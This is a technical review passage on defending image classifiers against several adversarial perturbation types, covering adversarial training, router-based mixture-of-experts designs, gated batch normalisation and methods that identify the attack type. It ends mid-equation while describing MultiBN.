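# Routing and specialised parameters for image classifiers that must resist several perturbation types

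## Why give different perturbation types separate parameters?

An image classifier, now almost always a neural network, assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes. Attackers can fool these networks with adversarial examples, which are images altered to make the network give a wrong answer, but so slightly that a person still sees the same object. The defence with the best record is to train the network on such images. However, a network trained to resist one type of change usually stays weak against others, and a network trained against several types at once loses some of its resistance to each. Since 2020, several research groups have tried to avoid this compromise by giving each type of change its own part of the network, or a whole network of its own. A learned component called a router chooses among them for each image.

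### What an attacker may change

A classifier receives a colour image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colours. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes used in much of this research, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, a second list of the same length. Researchers usually keep the change small by limiting its size under an ℓp norm, ‖δ‖p ≤ ε, and call the set of all perturbations within the limit a ball of radius ε. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares.

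The usual radii on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 (about 0.03) for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1, and they allow quite different changes to an image. Under the ℓ∞ limit, an attacker can change every colour value, but only by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, which looks like faint noise over the whole picture. Under the ℓ1 limit, the attacker can either turn four black pixels white or change every value by about one level. The ℓ2 limit allows a change of half the full range in one value, or a little over two levels in every value.

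None of these balls contains another. Croce and Hein (2021) calculate in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models* that the ℓ1 radius would have to grow from 12 to about 96 before the ℓ1 ball contained the whole ℓ∞ ball. A defence that covers only one ball therefore leaves part of the others uncovered. "Perturbation type" means any such set of permitted changes, including sets that no norm describes, such as small rotations and shifts.

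### Training against an attacker

The standard method for finding a damaging perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes the gradient of the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is, with respect to each input number. It then takes a step that raises the loss, pulls the result back into the ball if necessary, and repeats. The best step depends on the norm. For ℓ∞, every number moves by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. For ℓ2, the step follows the gradient itself. For ℓ1, the steepest step changes a single number, which makes the attack very slow. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) replaced it with a step that changes many of the most influential numbers at once.

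Adversarial training runs such an attack inside the training loop. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, write the objective as

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

where θ stands for the network's parameters, x_i for a training image, y_i for its correct label and L for the loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. PGD only approximates the maximum, so the method comes with no guarantee. Its standing rests on the fact that stronger attacks, which broke many rival defences, have not broken it.

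With several perturbation types S₁ to Sₙ there are two ways to count errors. Tramèr and Boneh write R(f; S) for the share of images on which at least one perturbation in S makes the classifier f answer wrongly, and define

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(f; S_i), \qquad R_{\text{max}} = R\Big(f;\ \bigcup_{i} S_i\Big).$$

The average risk gives every type equal weight. The union risk counts an image as an error if any permitted perturbation of any type fools the classifier, so it is the right measure when an attacker can choose the worst type for each image. Union accuracy is one minus the union risk, and it cannot exceed the accuracy against the hardest type.

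Even union accuracy doesn't account for attacks that blend perturbation types. When Tramèr and Boneh combined a reduced rotation with reduced ℓ∞ noise, a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell to 56.0%, from a union accuracy of 65.7% over those two types. Blending ℓ1 and ℓ∞ noise caused a smaller drop in another network, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

### How badly specialists do outside their specialty

A specialist is a model, or part of one, trained to resist one perturbation type. Liu, Tang and colleagues trained three specialists on CIFAR-10 in *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization* (2020), using ResNet-20, a small convolutional network. Their results are now mostly of historical interest because Croce and Hein later measured three other specialists with a larger network, PreAct ResNet-18, and a stronger ℓ1 attack. The table gives the percentage of test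 images that each specialist still classified correctly.

| Network | Trained on | No attack | ℓ1, radius 12 | ℓ2, radius 0.5 | ℓ∞, radius about 0.03 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | ℓ1 | 84.3 | 22.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-20 | ℓ2 | 87.9 | 34.2 | 51.0 | 19.3 | 19.0 |
| ResNet-20 | ℓ∞ | 84.2 | 17.9 | 50.3 | 42.1 | 17.8 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | ℓ1 | 85.9 | 59.5 | 64.9 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
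| PreAct ResNet-18 | ℓ2 | 88.9 | 25.3 | 68.7 | 27.3 | 20.9 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | ℓ∞ | 84.0 | 6.3 | 59.7 | 48.1 | 6.3 |

The top row looks wrong. The ℓ1-trained ResNet-20 does worse against ℓ1 attacks than the ℓ2-trained one, and almost any ℓ2 attack defeats it. The later ℓ1 specialist keeps 59.5% and 64.9% accuracy on the same two tests. The most likely cause of the ResNet-20's poor result is training against a weak ℓ1 attack, which gives little real robustness, but the networks also differ and nobody has isolated the reason. The 2020 row therefore should not count as evidence that ℓ1 training is useless.

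Both sets of figures show that ℓ1 and ℓ∞ specialists do poorly against each other's attacks. In the newer set, the ℓ∞ specialist keeps 6.3% against ℓ1 attacks, the ℓ1 specialist keeps 22.1% against ℓ∞ attacks, and no specialist exceeds 22.1% on the union. Robustness to ℓ2 is easier to achieve, and Croce and Hein offer a geometric reason. If a linear classifier resists the ℓ1 ball and the ℓ∞ ball, it also resists everything in their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains both. At the usual radii, an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.618 fits inside that hull, which is more than the 0.5 a defender needs. The largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside the union of the two balls has a radius of only about 0.219. Deep networks are not linear, but a network trained only on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations still kept 66.4% against ℓ2, about as much as networks trained on all three types. Defending against three perturbation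 types may therefore not require three specialists.

Robustness also fails to transfer between perturbation types on larger images. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) ran 32 attacks of five types against networks trained on 100 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Training against strong elastic deformations, which warp the picture smoothly, raised accuracy against strong deformations and lowered it against every other type. They also warn that comparing types at one radius each can mislead, because attacks of unequal strength make one type look harder than it is. This warning applies to the table above and to most results in this field.

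### A case where the conflict is provable

These measurements don't show whether the conflict comes from the data or only from how people train networks. Tramèr and Boneh proved that it can come from the data, using an artificial two-class problem from earlier work. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak. Each follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean yη, where η = α/√d for some constant α, so η shrinks toward zero as d grows. The sum of the weak features gives a good deal of information about the label, even though each one alone gives almost none.

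A classifier that uses only x₀ withstands any ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 1, because a change that small cannot flip the sign of x₀, but an ℓ1 attacker can defeat it by using the whole budget on x₀. A classifier that sums the weak features withstands ℓ1 budgets up to the order of √d, because the budget is small compared with the total, but an ℓ∞ attacker can defeat it by shifting every weak feature by 2η. By the theorem, when the ℓ∞ radius is 2η and the ℓ1 radius is 2, every classifier has an average risk of at least 1/2, which is no better than always answering +1.

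The ℓ∞ attacker can lower every weak feature of a class +1 example by 2η, which leaves a strong feature typical of class +1 and weak features typical of class −1. The ℓ1 attacker can produce exactly the same distribution from class −1 examples by flipping the strong feature, which takes an ℓ1 change of exactly 2. No classifier can therefore answer +1 in one case and −1 in the other. Someone who knew which attack had been used could do much better by relying on the strong feature x₀ after an ℓ∞ attack and on the sum of the weak features after an ℓ1 attack, but the input does not contain that information. The theorem also covers every possible classifier, including a router with two specialists, so separate parameters would gain nothing here.

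The proof makes strong assumptions: two classes, independent weak features, and budgets just large enough to overturn each kind of evidence. Tramèr and Boneh show that with other budgets, a non-linear classifier can resist both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations on the same distribution. The proof's result also holds for other pairs of dual norms (1/p + 1/q = 1, with p below 2) and nearly holds for ℓ∞ noise paired with rotations and shifts. It does not cover ℓ2, which is its own dual. Tramèr and Boneh claim only that networks may rely on superficial statistics that share some properties of the toy problem, not that photographs behave this way.

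### One network for every type

The usual approach keeps one network and changes what it trains on. Averaging, the "avg" strategy of Tramèr and Boneh, attacks each training image once per perturbation type and trains the network on all the results. For three types, this takes about three times as much compute as ordinary adversarial training. Because it minimises average risk, it can also leave the network weak against the hardest type.

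Worst-case training, or the "max" strategy, runs the same attacks as averaging but trains only on the result with the highest loss. It targets union risk directly and takes about as much computation as averaging.

Multi steepest descent (MSD), from Maini and colleagues, merges the attacks into one. At each step, it tries an ℓ1, an ℓ2 and an ℓ∞ move from the current perturbation and keeps the one that raises the loss most. All three moves use the same gradient calculation, which reduces the compute to roughly twice that of ordinary adversarial training.

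Averaging, worst-case training and MSD all beat any specialist on the union. With PreAct ResNet-18, Croce and Hein measured union accuracies of 40.1%, 44.0% and 43.9% respectively. But the worst-case network does less well than the specialists on each individual type. It keeps 48.6% against ℓ1, where the ℓ1 specialist keeps 59.5%, and it loses 2 to 3 points against each of the other types and at least 3.6 points on unperturbed images. Scores for the same method also vary considerably between papers. On CIFAR-10, MSD has a union accuracy of 47.0% in the paper that introduced it, 43.9% in Croce and Hein's, and 37.9% in the ResNet-20 experiments of Liu and colleagues. The networks and attacks differ, so a new design's margin over MSD depends heavily on which MSD result it is compared with.

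Joint training can also fail in a way that ordinary tests miss. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which most pixels are black, Tramèr and Boneh found that networks trained on all three perturbation types learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, which stops ℓ∞ noise. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can push a few pixels past the threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow and the network looks robust when it is not. This is called gradient masking. Gradient-free attacks reduced accuracy to 52%.

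Even if a router always recognises the perturbation type and passes the image to the matching specialist, its union accuracy cannot exceed the weakest specialist's accuracy on its own type. It reaches that limit only if the specialists fail on the same images, because the attacker needs just one of them to fail. With the PreAct ResNet-18 specialists, the limit is 48.1%, about 4 points above the best single network. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Tramèr and Boneh, which used smaller radii and only ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, the limit was 66.2%, 5 points above the best single network's 61.1%. A much larger gain reported for a routed design must come from better specialists than these, weak baselines or weak attacks.

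### Routers, and where to separate

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, one of the newest routed designs, trace the compromise to competing objectives within a single set of parameters. On that diagnosis, the remedy is to let the objectives have different parameters, and something must then decide which parameters an image passes through. In their notation the router takes the image's features h and computes a weight for each of K specialists,

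$$\pi(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(g_\phi(h)\big),$$

where g is a small learned function with parameters φ and the softmax turns its K scores into positive weights that add up to one. Hard routing uses only the specialist with the largest weight. Soft routing runs all of them and adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights. A network with several parallel sub-networks and a router of this kind is a mixture of experts. With hard routing, extra experts add parameters but hardly any computation per image.

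Designers have separated parameters at three levels, and the smallest change is to the normalisation layers. A batch normalisation layer subtracts a stored mean from each channel of features, divides by a stored standard deviation, and then rescales the result. Liu and colleagues observed that clean, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ images produce visibly different means and variances, so their gated batch normalisation keeps separate statistics for each type of image and shares the convolutional weights.

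Other designs separate some of the layers. Zhang and Wang duplicate only those that matter most for robustness. *RoME* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) keeps one shared backbone and makes each expert a low-rank update to it, which adds few parameters. The most separated designs use complete models. *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness* (Maini, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced PROTECTOR, which puts a classifier of perturbation types in front of separately trained specialists. Using whole models keeps the competing objectives fully apart, but storage grows with every type, and each model has to learn separately what the types have in common.

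### The router's input belongs to the attacker

During training, the correct branch is known because the training program generated the perturbation. In use, there is no such label. Liu and colleagues point out that earlier work with separate normalisation for clean and adversarial images relied on a person to select the branch, which is impossible in a deployed defence. The router has to infer the type from an image whose perturbation was chosen by the attacker. Sometimes no single type is correct, since a small enough perturbation lies inside all three balls.

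The attacker can therefore succeed either by beating the specialist that the router ought to choose or by steering the image to a specialist that is weak against the perturbation. The table shows how much the second route could help. Under ℓ1 attack, the ℓ∞ specialist classifies 6.3% of images correctly, compared with 59.5% for the ℓ1 specialist. Zhang and Wang highlight this danger and exclude from their pool any expert that is too weak outside its specialty. Tramèr and Boneh had already cautioned in 2019 that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one type, may be robust to neither. In a footnote, they also sketched what was in effect an early router. Rotating a CIFAR-10 image leaves black filler at the edges, so a simple rule can send images with filler to the rotation specialist and all others to the ℓ∞ specialist. They said this rule achieves the best possible average accuracy,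 but not necessarily the best union accuracy.

PROTECTOR argues for optimism about routing because a perturbation shaped to mislead the type classifier is less effective against the specialist behind it. In the toy problem, however, the two damaging attacks produce identical inputs, so an attacker can disguise the perturbation type without weakening the attack. How close photographs are to either case depends on how clear a trace each perturbation type leaves in an image, and on how much an attacker must weaken the attack to remove that trace.

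## Can a model tell which type of perturbation it has been given?

Standard attacks of different types leave different traces in an image, and a small network can often tell them apart. On CIFAR-10, the first router in gated batch normalisation correctly labels inputs as clean, ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ about 85% of the time. But better training cannot make such a router perfect, because the sets of allowed perturbations overlap and an attacker may pick one that belongs to several sets.

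### The best attacks on a linear classifier

Liu and colleagues built gated batch normalisation on what they call the multi-domain hypothesis, which holds that images perturbed in different ways follow different, separable distributions. They prove a version of it for a linear classifier with two classes, +1 and −1. This classifier answers with the sign of wᵀx + b, where w is a list of weights, one per input value, and b is a constant. For an image with label y, the loss rises as y(wᵀx + b) falls. A perturbation δ changes that quantity by y wᵀδ, so the attacker wants −y wᵀδ to be as large as the budget ε allows. The best choices under the three norms are

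$$\delta_1 = -y\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)\,e_i, \qquad \delta_2 = -y\,\epsilon\,\frac{w}{\|w\|_2}, \qquad \delta_\infty = -y\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w),$$

where i is the position of the largest weight, ignoring signs, and e_i is a list with a 1 in that position and 0 everywhere else. These are the steepest PGD steps for the three norms, scaled up to the full budget, so the ℓ1 attacker spends everything on one value.

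None of these perturbations depends on the image. Every image of a class moves by the same vector, so an attack shifts the whole distribution without changing its shape. Liu and colleagues measure how far apart the shifted distributions are with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest root-mean-square distance by which one would have to move the points of one distribution to obtain the other. For two shifted copies of the same distribution, it equals the length of the difference between the two shifts. With d input values, this gives

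$$W(\ell_1,\ell_\infty) = \epsilon\sqrt{d-1}, \quad W(\ell_1,\ell_2) = \epsilon\sqrt{2 - \frac{2|w_i|}{\|w\|_2}}, \quad W(\ell_2,\ell_\infty) = \epsilon\sqrt{d+1-\frac{2\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}}.$$

The first formula holds because δ₁ and δ∞ agree in position i and differ by ε in each of the other d − 1 positions. The other two formulas come from adding the squared lengths of the two shifts and subtracting twice their inner product. All three distances are positive except in special cases, such as a classifier with only one non-zero weight, where the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks coincide.

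The proof uses the same ε for every norm, which nobody does in practice. With separate radii, the third distance becomes

$$W(\ell_2,\ell_\infty) = \sqrt{\epsilon_2^2 + d\,\epsilon_\infty^2 - 2\,\epsilon_2\,\epsilon_\infty\,\frac{\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}}.$$

Suppose now that all the weights have the same absolute value. Then ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ equals √d, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations point in the same direction, and the distance shrinks to |ε₂ − √d ε∞|. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. With the radii of 0.5 and 0.03 that Liu and colleagues use, the ℓ2 attack changes each value by about 0.009 and the ℓ∞ attack changes each value by 0.03, so the two attacks differ only in size. If the ℓ2 radius were about 1.66, they would be identical and the distance would be zero. The claim that different types always form different distributions therefore depends on the radii.

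Real weights vary in size. If they are normally distributed around zero, the angle between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations is about 37 degrees, while the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations are almost perpendicular. Judged by direction alone, ℓ2 is therefore much harder to tell from ℓ∞ than ℓ1 is. The linear model also leaves out the limits on pixel values. If each value must stay between 0 and 1, an ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 12 has to change at least 12 values to use all of it.

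### Different distributions, similar images

A positive distance between two distributions does not guarantee that a single image can be traced to the right one. For example, two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and means 0.1 apart have a distance of 0.1 between them, but the best possible guess about which one a single number came from is right only 52% of the time. Photographs differ from one another far more than an attack changes any of them, so a router has to detect a small change amid much larger ordinary variation.

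The linear proof also compares attacks on images of one known class. A router is not given the class, and each of the three shifts reverses direction when the label changes. In the toy problem of Tramèr and Boneh, the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks produce different distributions within one class, but each attack produces the same distribution as the other attack does on the opposite class. With equal numbers of both classes, the two overall distributions are therefore identical, and a router can do no better than chance.

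Maini and colleagues' paper on PROTECTOR has a more encouraging result. They prove, also on a toy task, that adversarial examples of different perturbation types have different distributions, so they can be distinguished. They support the theorem with experiments on several ℓp attacks and on common corruptions, such as noise or blur that no attacker has optimised. Neither result establishes whether a model can distinguish perturbation types in photographs. The exact match in Tramèr and Boneh's problem depends on specially chosen budgets, and a proof that particular attacks differ is weak evidence that a model could identify the type when an attacker can choose any perturbation in the set.

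### What the gates recognise

Liu and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements for natural images. Each normalisation layer in their networks has its own gate, a small classifier that uses the layer's features to estimate whether the image is clean or has an ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ perturbation. Their CIFAR-10 network, ResNet-20, has 19 gates, and their smaller MNIST network, LeNet, has two. The table gives the percentage of images of each kind that selected gates labelled correctly, where guessing would give 25%.

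| Data | Gate | Clean | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1st | 79.7 | 85.2 | 88.7 | 84.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2nd | 77.2 | 84.5 | 85.9 | 83.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7th | 71.7 | 81.2 | 67.9 | 78.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8th | 65.2 | 74.5 | 67.2 | 75.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19th | 62.7 | 67.9 | 63.4 | 69.4 |
| MNIST | 1st | 96.7 | 78.2 | 92.3 | 98.6 |
| MNIST | 2nd | 94.2 | 74.5 | 89.9 | 98.8 |

All of these figures are well above chance, but those on CIFAR-10 are far from perfect. Even the best gate misclassifies a fifth of the clean images as attacked, and by the last layer more than a third of the clean and ℓ2 images get the wrong label.

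Gates deeper in the network identify the perturbation type less accurately. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the features of different perturbation types becoming more entangled in later layers. That fits the purpose of a classifier, whose later layers should keep what identifies a dog or a ship and discard the noise. Part of the fall from the first gate to the second may occur because the first gate contains two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, while all the later gates contain only fully connected layers. But accuracy continues to fall from the second gate to the nineteenth, which share the same basic design, so the difference in design cannot account for most of the decline.

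Accuracy drops by 6.5 points on clean images and 6.7 points on ℓ1 images between the seventh and eighth gates, where a standard ResNet-20 first halves the resolution of its features. Losing fine spatial detail would plausibly remove some evidence of the perturbation type, although nobody has tested that explanation.

The ResNet-20 gates do best in the first layer, yet when Liu and colleagues trained two larger networks with separate normalisation branches, the means and variances for clean, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ images were almost indistinguishable in that layer. They suggest that the convolutional layers in the first gate pick up differences that the means and variances miss. A channel's mean and variance measure how strong its features are, but not how they are arranged across the image. Twelve strongly altered pixels and a faint pattern over the whole image could have similar means and variances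 but produce different responses in a filter applied to small patches. If so, perturbation types are distinguishable mainly by their texture, and the separate statistics that motivated gated batch normalisation are a poor guide to how recognisable the types are.

The gates were trained and tested on PGD perturbations with the same fixed radii. A gate could therefore score well by learning patterns specific to PGD at those radii. The table does not show how it would label a weaker ℓ∞ perturbation or one from a different algorithm.

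### Working backwards from the image

Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022) treat identifying the attack as a problem in its own right. In *Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks*, they try to split an attacked image x′ into a clean image and a perturbation, and to identify the perturbation's type. Many pairs of image and perturbation add up to the same x′, so they need further assumptions to make the problem solvable.

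They assume that examples they have already collected can approximate both parts. One dictionary, D_s, holds clean training images in blocks, one block per class. A second, D_a, holds the perturbations that ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks produce on training images, with one block for each combination of class and type. The method then looks for an explanation of x′ that draws on as few blocks as possible:

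$$\min_{c_s,\,c_a}\ \sum_i \|c_s[i]\|_2 + \sum_{i,j}\|c_a[i][j]\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x' = D_s c_s + D_a c_a .$$

Here c_s and c_a are the weights on the stored examples, i runs over the classes and j over the attack types. Minimising the sum of the block lengths pushes most blocks to zero. In practice, the algorithm allows a small mismatch between the two sides of the equation. It first picks the class whose block best accounts for the image, then, within that class, the attack type whose block best accounts for the perturbation.

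The assumption about perturbations has some justification for networks that use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. Such a network divides the space of images into regions and behaves linearly inside each one. The gradients at all images in a region are then combinations of the same few directions, so an attack on a new image should resemble a combination of attacks on training images from the same region. This argument requires the region to contain a training image of the right class. Thaker and colleagues consider that requirement reasonable because other researchers have trained ReLU networks with large linear regions.

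They prove that the method finds the correct class and type when

$$\gamma(D_{\text{correct}}) < \theta(S_{\text{correct}}, D_{\text{rest}}).$$

The left side is the covering radius, which is small when the stored examples of the correct class and type are spread evenly over the space they span. The right side is the smallest angle between any point in that space and the examples in all the other blocks. The condition therefore requires that the correct examples leave no large gaps and that examples from other classes and attack types point in clearly different directions. It depends only on the dictionaries, so one can in principle check it before any attack. It fails when two attack types point in the same direction, as the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks do on a linear classifier with equal weights.

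The measured accuracy is modest, and for ℓ1 perturbations it is only slightly above the 33% expected from guessing among the three types. On Extended YaleB, a collection of face photographs of 38 people in varied lighting, the method correctly identifies the type for 39% of ℓ1, 76% of ℓ2 and 52% of ℓ∞ perturbations. On MNIST, the figures are 36.6%, 46% and 73.2%.

Liu and colleagues' first MNIST gate reaches 78.2%, 92.3% and 98.6% on the same three types, at the same radii and with one more possible answer. A learned recogniser can therefore do much better than Thaker and colleagues' method, although they attacked an undefended network, while the network behind the gate had been trained to resist all three types. Perturbations depend on the network they target, so those made against a robust network may be easier to tell apart.

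Thaker and colleagues also say that an earlier method, evidently the one in PROTECTOR, separates only ℓ∞ attacks from a combined group of ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Accuracy on this two-way task is therefore not comparable with accuracy on the three-way task, and a high two-way score would not show that a recogniser can tell ℓ1 from ℓ2. A two-way router may still be enough for a defence, because training on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ alone already produces good robustness to ℓ2.

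Their method also identifies the content of the image far more reliably than the attack type. On the face photographs, it identifies the right person in 96.3% of attacked images but the right attack type in only 55.7%, both averaged over the three types. The system can still classify an image correctly after mistaking one type for another, as long as the part that receives the image can handle the perturbation. How much each mistake harms the final classification therefore matters more for a routed defence than how many mistakes it makes.

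Although its dictionary contains only PGD perturbations, the method also recognises some perturbations made by other algorithms. On MNIST, it recognises 79.0% of perturbations from an ℓ∞ attack that adds momentum to its steps, and 60.4% and 57.8% of those from two ℓ2 attacks that search for small perturbations instead of using up a fixed budget. All three figures are higher than for PGD attacks of the same type. The test included no new ℓ1 attacks, the type that the method handles worst.

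Another line of work identifies the attack algorithm rather than the perturbation type. *Detecting and Recovering Adversarial Examples* (2022) uses a U-Net, a network that takes in an image and produces another, to extract the perturbation. A second network then classifies the perturbation as coming from one of three attacks, PGD, C&W or DeepFool. Each attack left a recognisable texture in this experiment, and the researchers report that the texture persisted in perturbations made against other networks. This helps to trace an attack, but two algorithms that search the same ℓ2 ball can leave different textures. A router that has learned textures could therefore send a new ℓ2 attack to the wrong specialist, even though the right one was trained against the whole ball.

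A model may need very few examples to learn to recognise perturbations. SimCat, the method in *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks*, adds a linear classifier to SimCLR, an image encoder trained on unlabelled photographs. With five pairs of clean and attacked images from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it detects ℓ∞ PGD attacks with over 85% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. On ImageNet, it learns to distinguish eight kinds of attack using 25 examples of each. Ordinary attacks evidently leave traces that a general-purpose encoder captures without special training on perturbations.

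### One perturbation, several types

In all these experiments, the correct label is the name of the attack that the researchers ran, but the perturbation alone doesn't always determine that label, because the sets of allowed perturbations overlap. For example, suppose the radii for a CIFAR-10 image are 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 0.03 for ℓ∞, and each of the image's 3,072 values changes by 12/3072, or about 0.0039, which is roughly one brightness level. The ℓ1 size of this change is exactly 12, its ℓ2 size is 0.0039 × √3072, or about 0.22, and its ℓ∞ size is 0.0039. The change therefore lies in all three balls, whether each value goes up or down. An ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacker could have made it, and it is impossible to tell from the image which one did. A perturbation of zero, which leaves the image clean, also belongs to every set.

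Models can recognise the perturbation type in experiments because ordinary attacks usually use the whole budget. An ℓ∞ attack that moves every value by 0.03 has an ℓ1 size of about 92 and an ℓ2 size of about 1.66, far outside the other two balls. At full strength, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks are therefore easy to tell apart in principle. The ℓ2 attack is less distinct because, on the linear classifier with equal weights, the strongest one changes each value by only 0.009 and so also lies well inside the ℓ∞ ball. With normally distributed weights, about three of the 3,072 values change by more than 0.03, and the rest of the perturbation would qualify as an ℓ∞ attack.

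The overlap makes the labels ambiguous, but if a perturbation lies in all three balls, any choice by the router is defensible, because every specialist has trained against perturbations of that kind and size. The danger comes from perturbations that lie outside the chosen specialist's ball but close enough to look as if they belong in it.

The equal-weights classifier shows how this could happen. Suppose a router can measure exactly how much each value has changed, and sets its threshold halfway between the 0.009 of the ℓ2 attack and the 0.03 of the ℓ∞ attack. It then labels both attacks perfectly. But an ℓ∞ attacker who changes every value by 0.019 instead of 0.03 stays just below the threshold, so the router sends the image to the ℓ2 specialist. The perturbation has an ℓ2 size of about 1.05, more than twice the limit that specialist was trained for. The attacker gives up only a little over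 a third of the ℓ∞ attack's strength to fool this router, compared with the 70% needed to imitate the ℓ2 attack.

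## How does gated batch normalisation work, and what did it achieve?

Gated batch normalisation puts a small router into every normalisation layer. Clean, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ images share all the convolutional weights, but each kind has its own means and variances. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues reported a union accuracy of 48.7% for this design, compared with 37.9% for MSD on the same small network.

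### What batch normalisation does

A convolutional layer produces many channels, each holding the responses of one learned filter across the image. Batch normalisation puts every channel on a common scale before the next layer uses it. For a value x in a channel, it computes

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + c}}, \qquad y = \gamma\,\hat{x} + \beta$$

where μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learns along with its other weights. During training, μ and σ² come from the current batch of images. The layer also keeps a running average of both and uses the stored values at test time, so the answer for one image doesn't depend on which other images arrive with it.

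Stored statistics only suit images like those that produced them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a channel has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 on attacked images. A layer trained on equal numbers of both stores a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.87 (a variance of 3.5). After normalisation, the clean images have a mean of −0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.53, while the attacked images have a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 1.07, so the next layer still receives two different distributions. Normalising each population with its own statistics would give both a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

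### Two branches and no way to choose

An early use of separate batch normalisation statistics was to improve accuracy rather than to defend against attacks. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) trained ordinary classifiers on additional adversarial examples, which passed through an auxiliary set of batch normalisation layers. This method, AdvProp, raised the ImageNet accuracy of a large network, EfficientNet-B7, by 0.7 points. Because AdvProp targets ordinary photographs, it can use the main batch normalisation layers for every test image.

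Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, used the same structure to make networks robust. They trained ResNet-152, a 152-layer network, on ImageNet and attacked it with 2,000 steps of PGD. The attack could change each colour value by up to 16 of 255 levels to make the network predict a randomly chosen wrong class. A network trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images classified 20.9% of attacked images correctly. When they removed the clean images from training, this rose to 39.2%.

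Xie and Yuille suspected that clean images did so much damage because of the normalisation layers, for the reason the invented numbers above illustrate. They put clean and attacked images in separate batches, gave each kind its own batch normalisation layers and shared the rest of the network. With the layers for attacked images, the network kept 38.3% accuracy under attack, almost as much as the network that had never trained on clean images. With the layers for clean images, it classified 79.3% of unattacked images correctly, slightly more than the 78.9% of a network trained only on clean images.

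One set of convolutional weights can therefore support both tasks about as well as two separate networks. But no single setting of the network produces both figures, so Xie and Yuille report each branch separately.

They also looked at the stored statistics in 20 randomly chosen channels. Attacked images produced larger means and variances than clean ones, even though both had passed through the same filters. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) shows a similar gap, but between two networks trained separately, so differences in their weights could explain part of it. That paper's remedy is to remove batch normalisation. Xie and Yuille had already suggested a milder alternative, group normalisation, which computes its statistics from each image alone and so never mixes clean and attacked images. Both remedies avoid having to choose a branch because they don't use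 separate branches.

### MultiBN and its detector

In *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, Lo and Patel (2020) kept the branches and trained a network to choose among them. Their design, MultiBN, defends classifiers that recognise human actions in short videos. Every normalisation layer has three branches, one for clean videos, one for ℓp attacks and one for "physically realizable" attacks, which imitate something an attacker could place in front of the camera. The ℓp branch trains on ℓ∞ PGD with a limit of 4/255. The physical branch trains on a rectangular occlusion attack, which can change pixels without limit inside a 30 by 30 rectangle of each 112 by 112 frame.

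A separate video classifier, a three-dimensional ResNet-18, looks at the input once and estimates which of the three kinds it is. Sending the video only to the most probable branch would involve a step with no useful gradient, so Lo and Patel could not have trained the whole system together. Instead they mix the branches in each layer with weights from the Gumbel-softmax function,

$$\rho_k = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_k + G_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log \pi_j + G_j)/\tau\big)}, \qquad \hat{z} = \sum_k \rho_k z_k .$$

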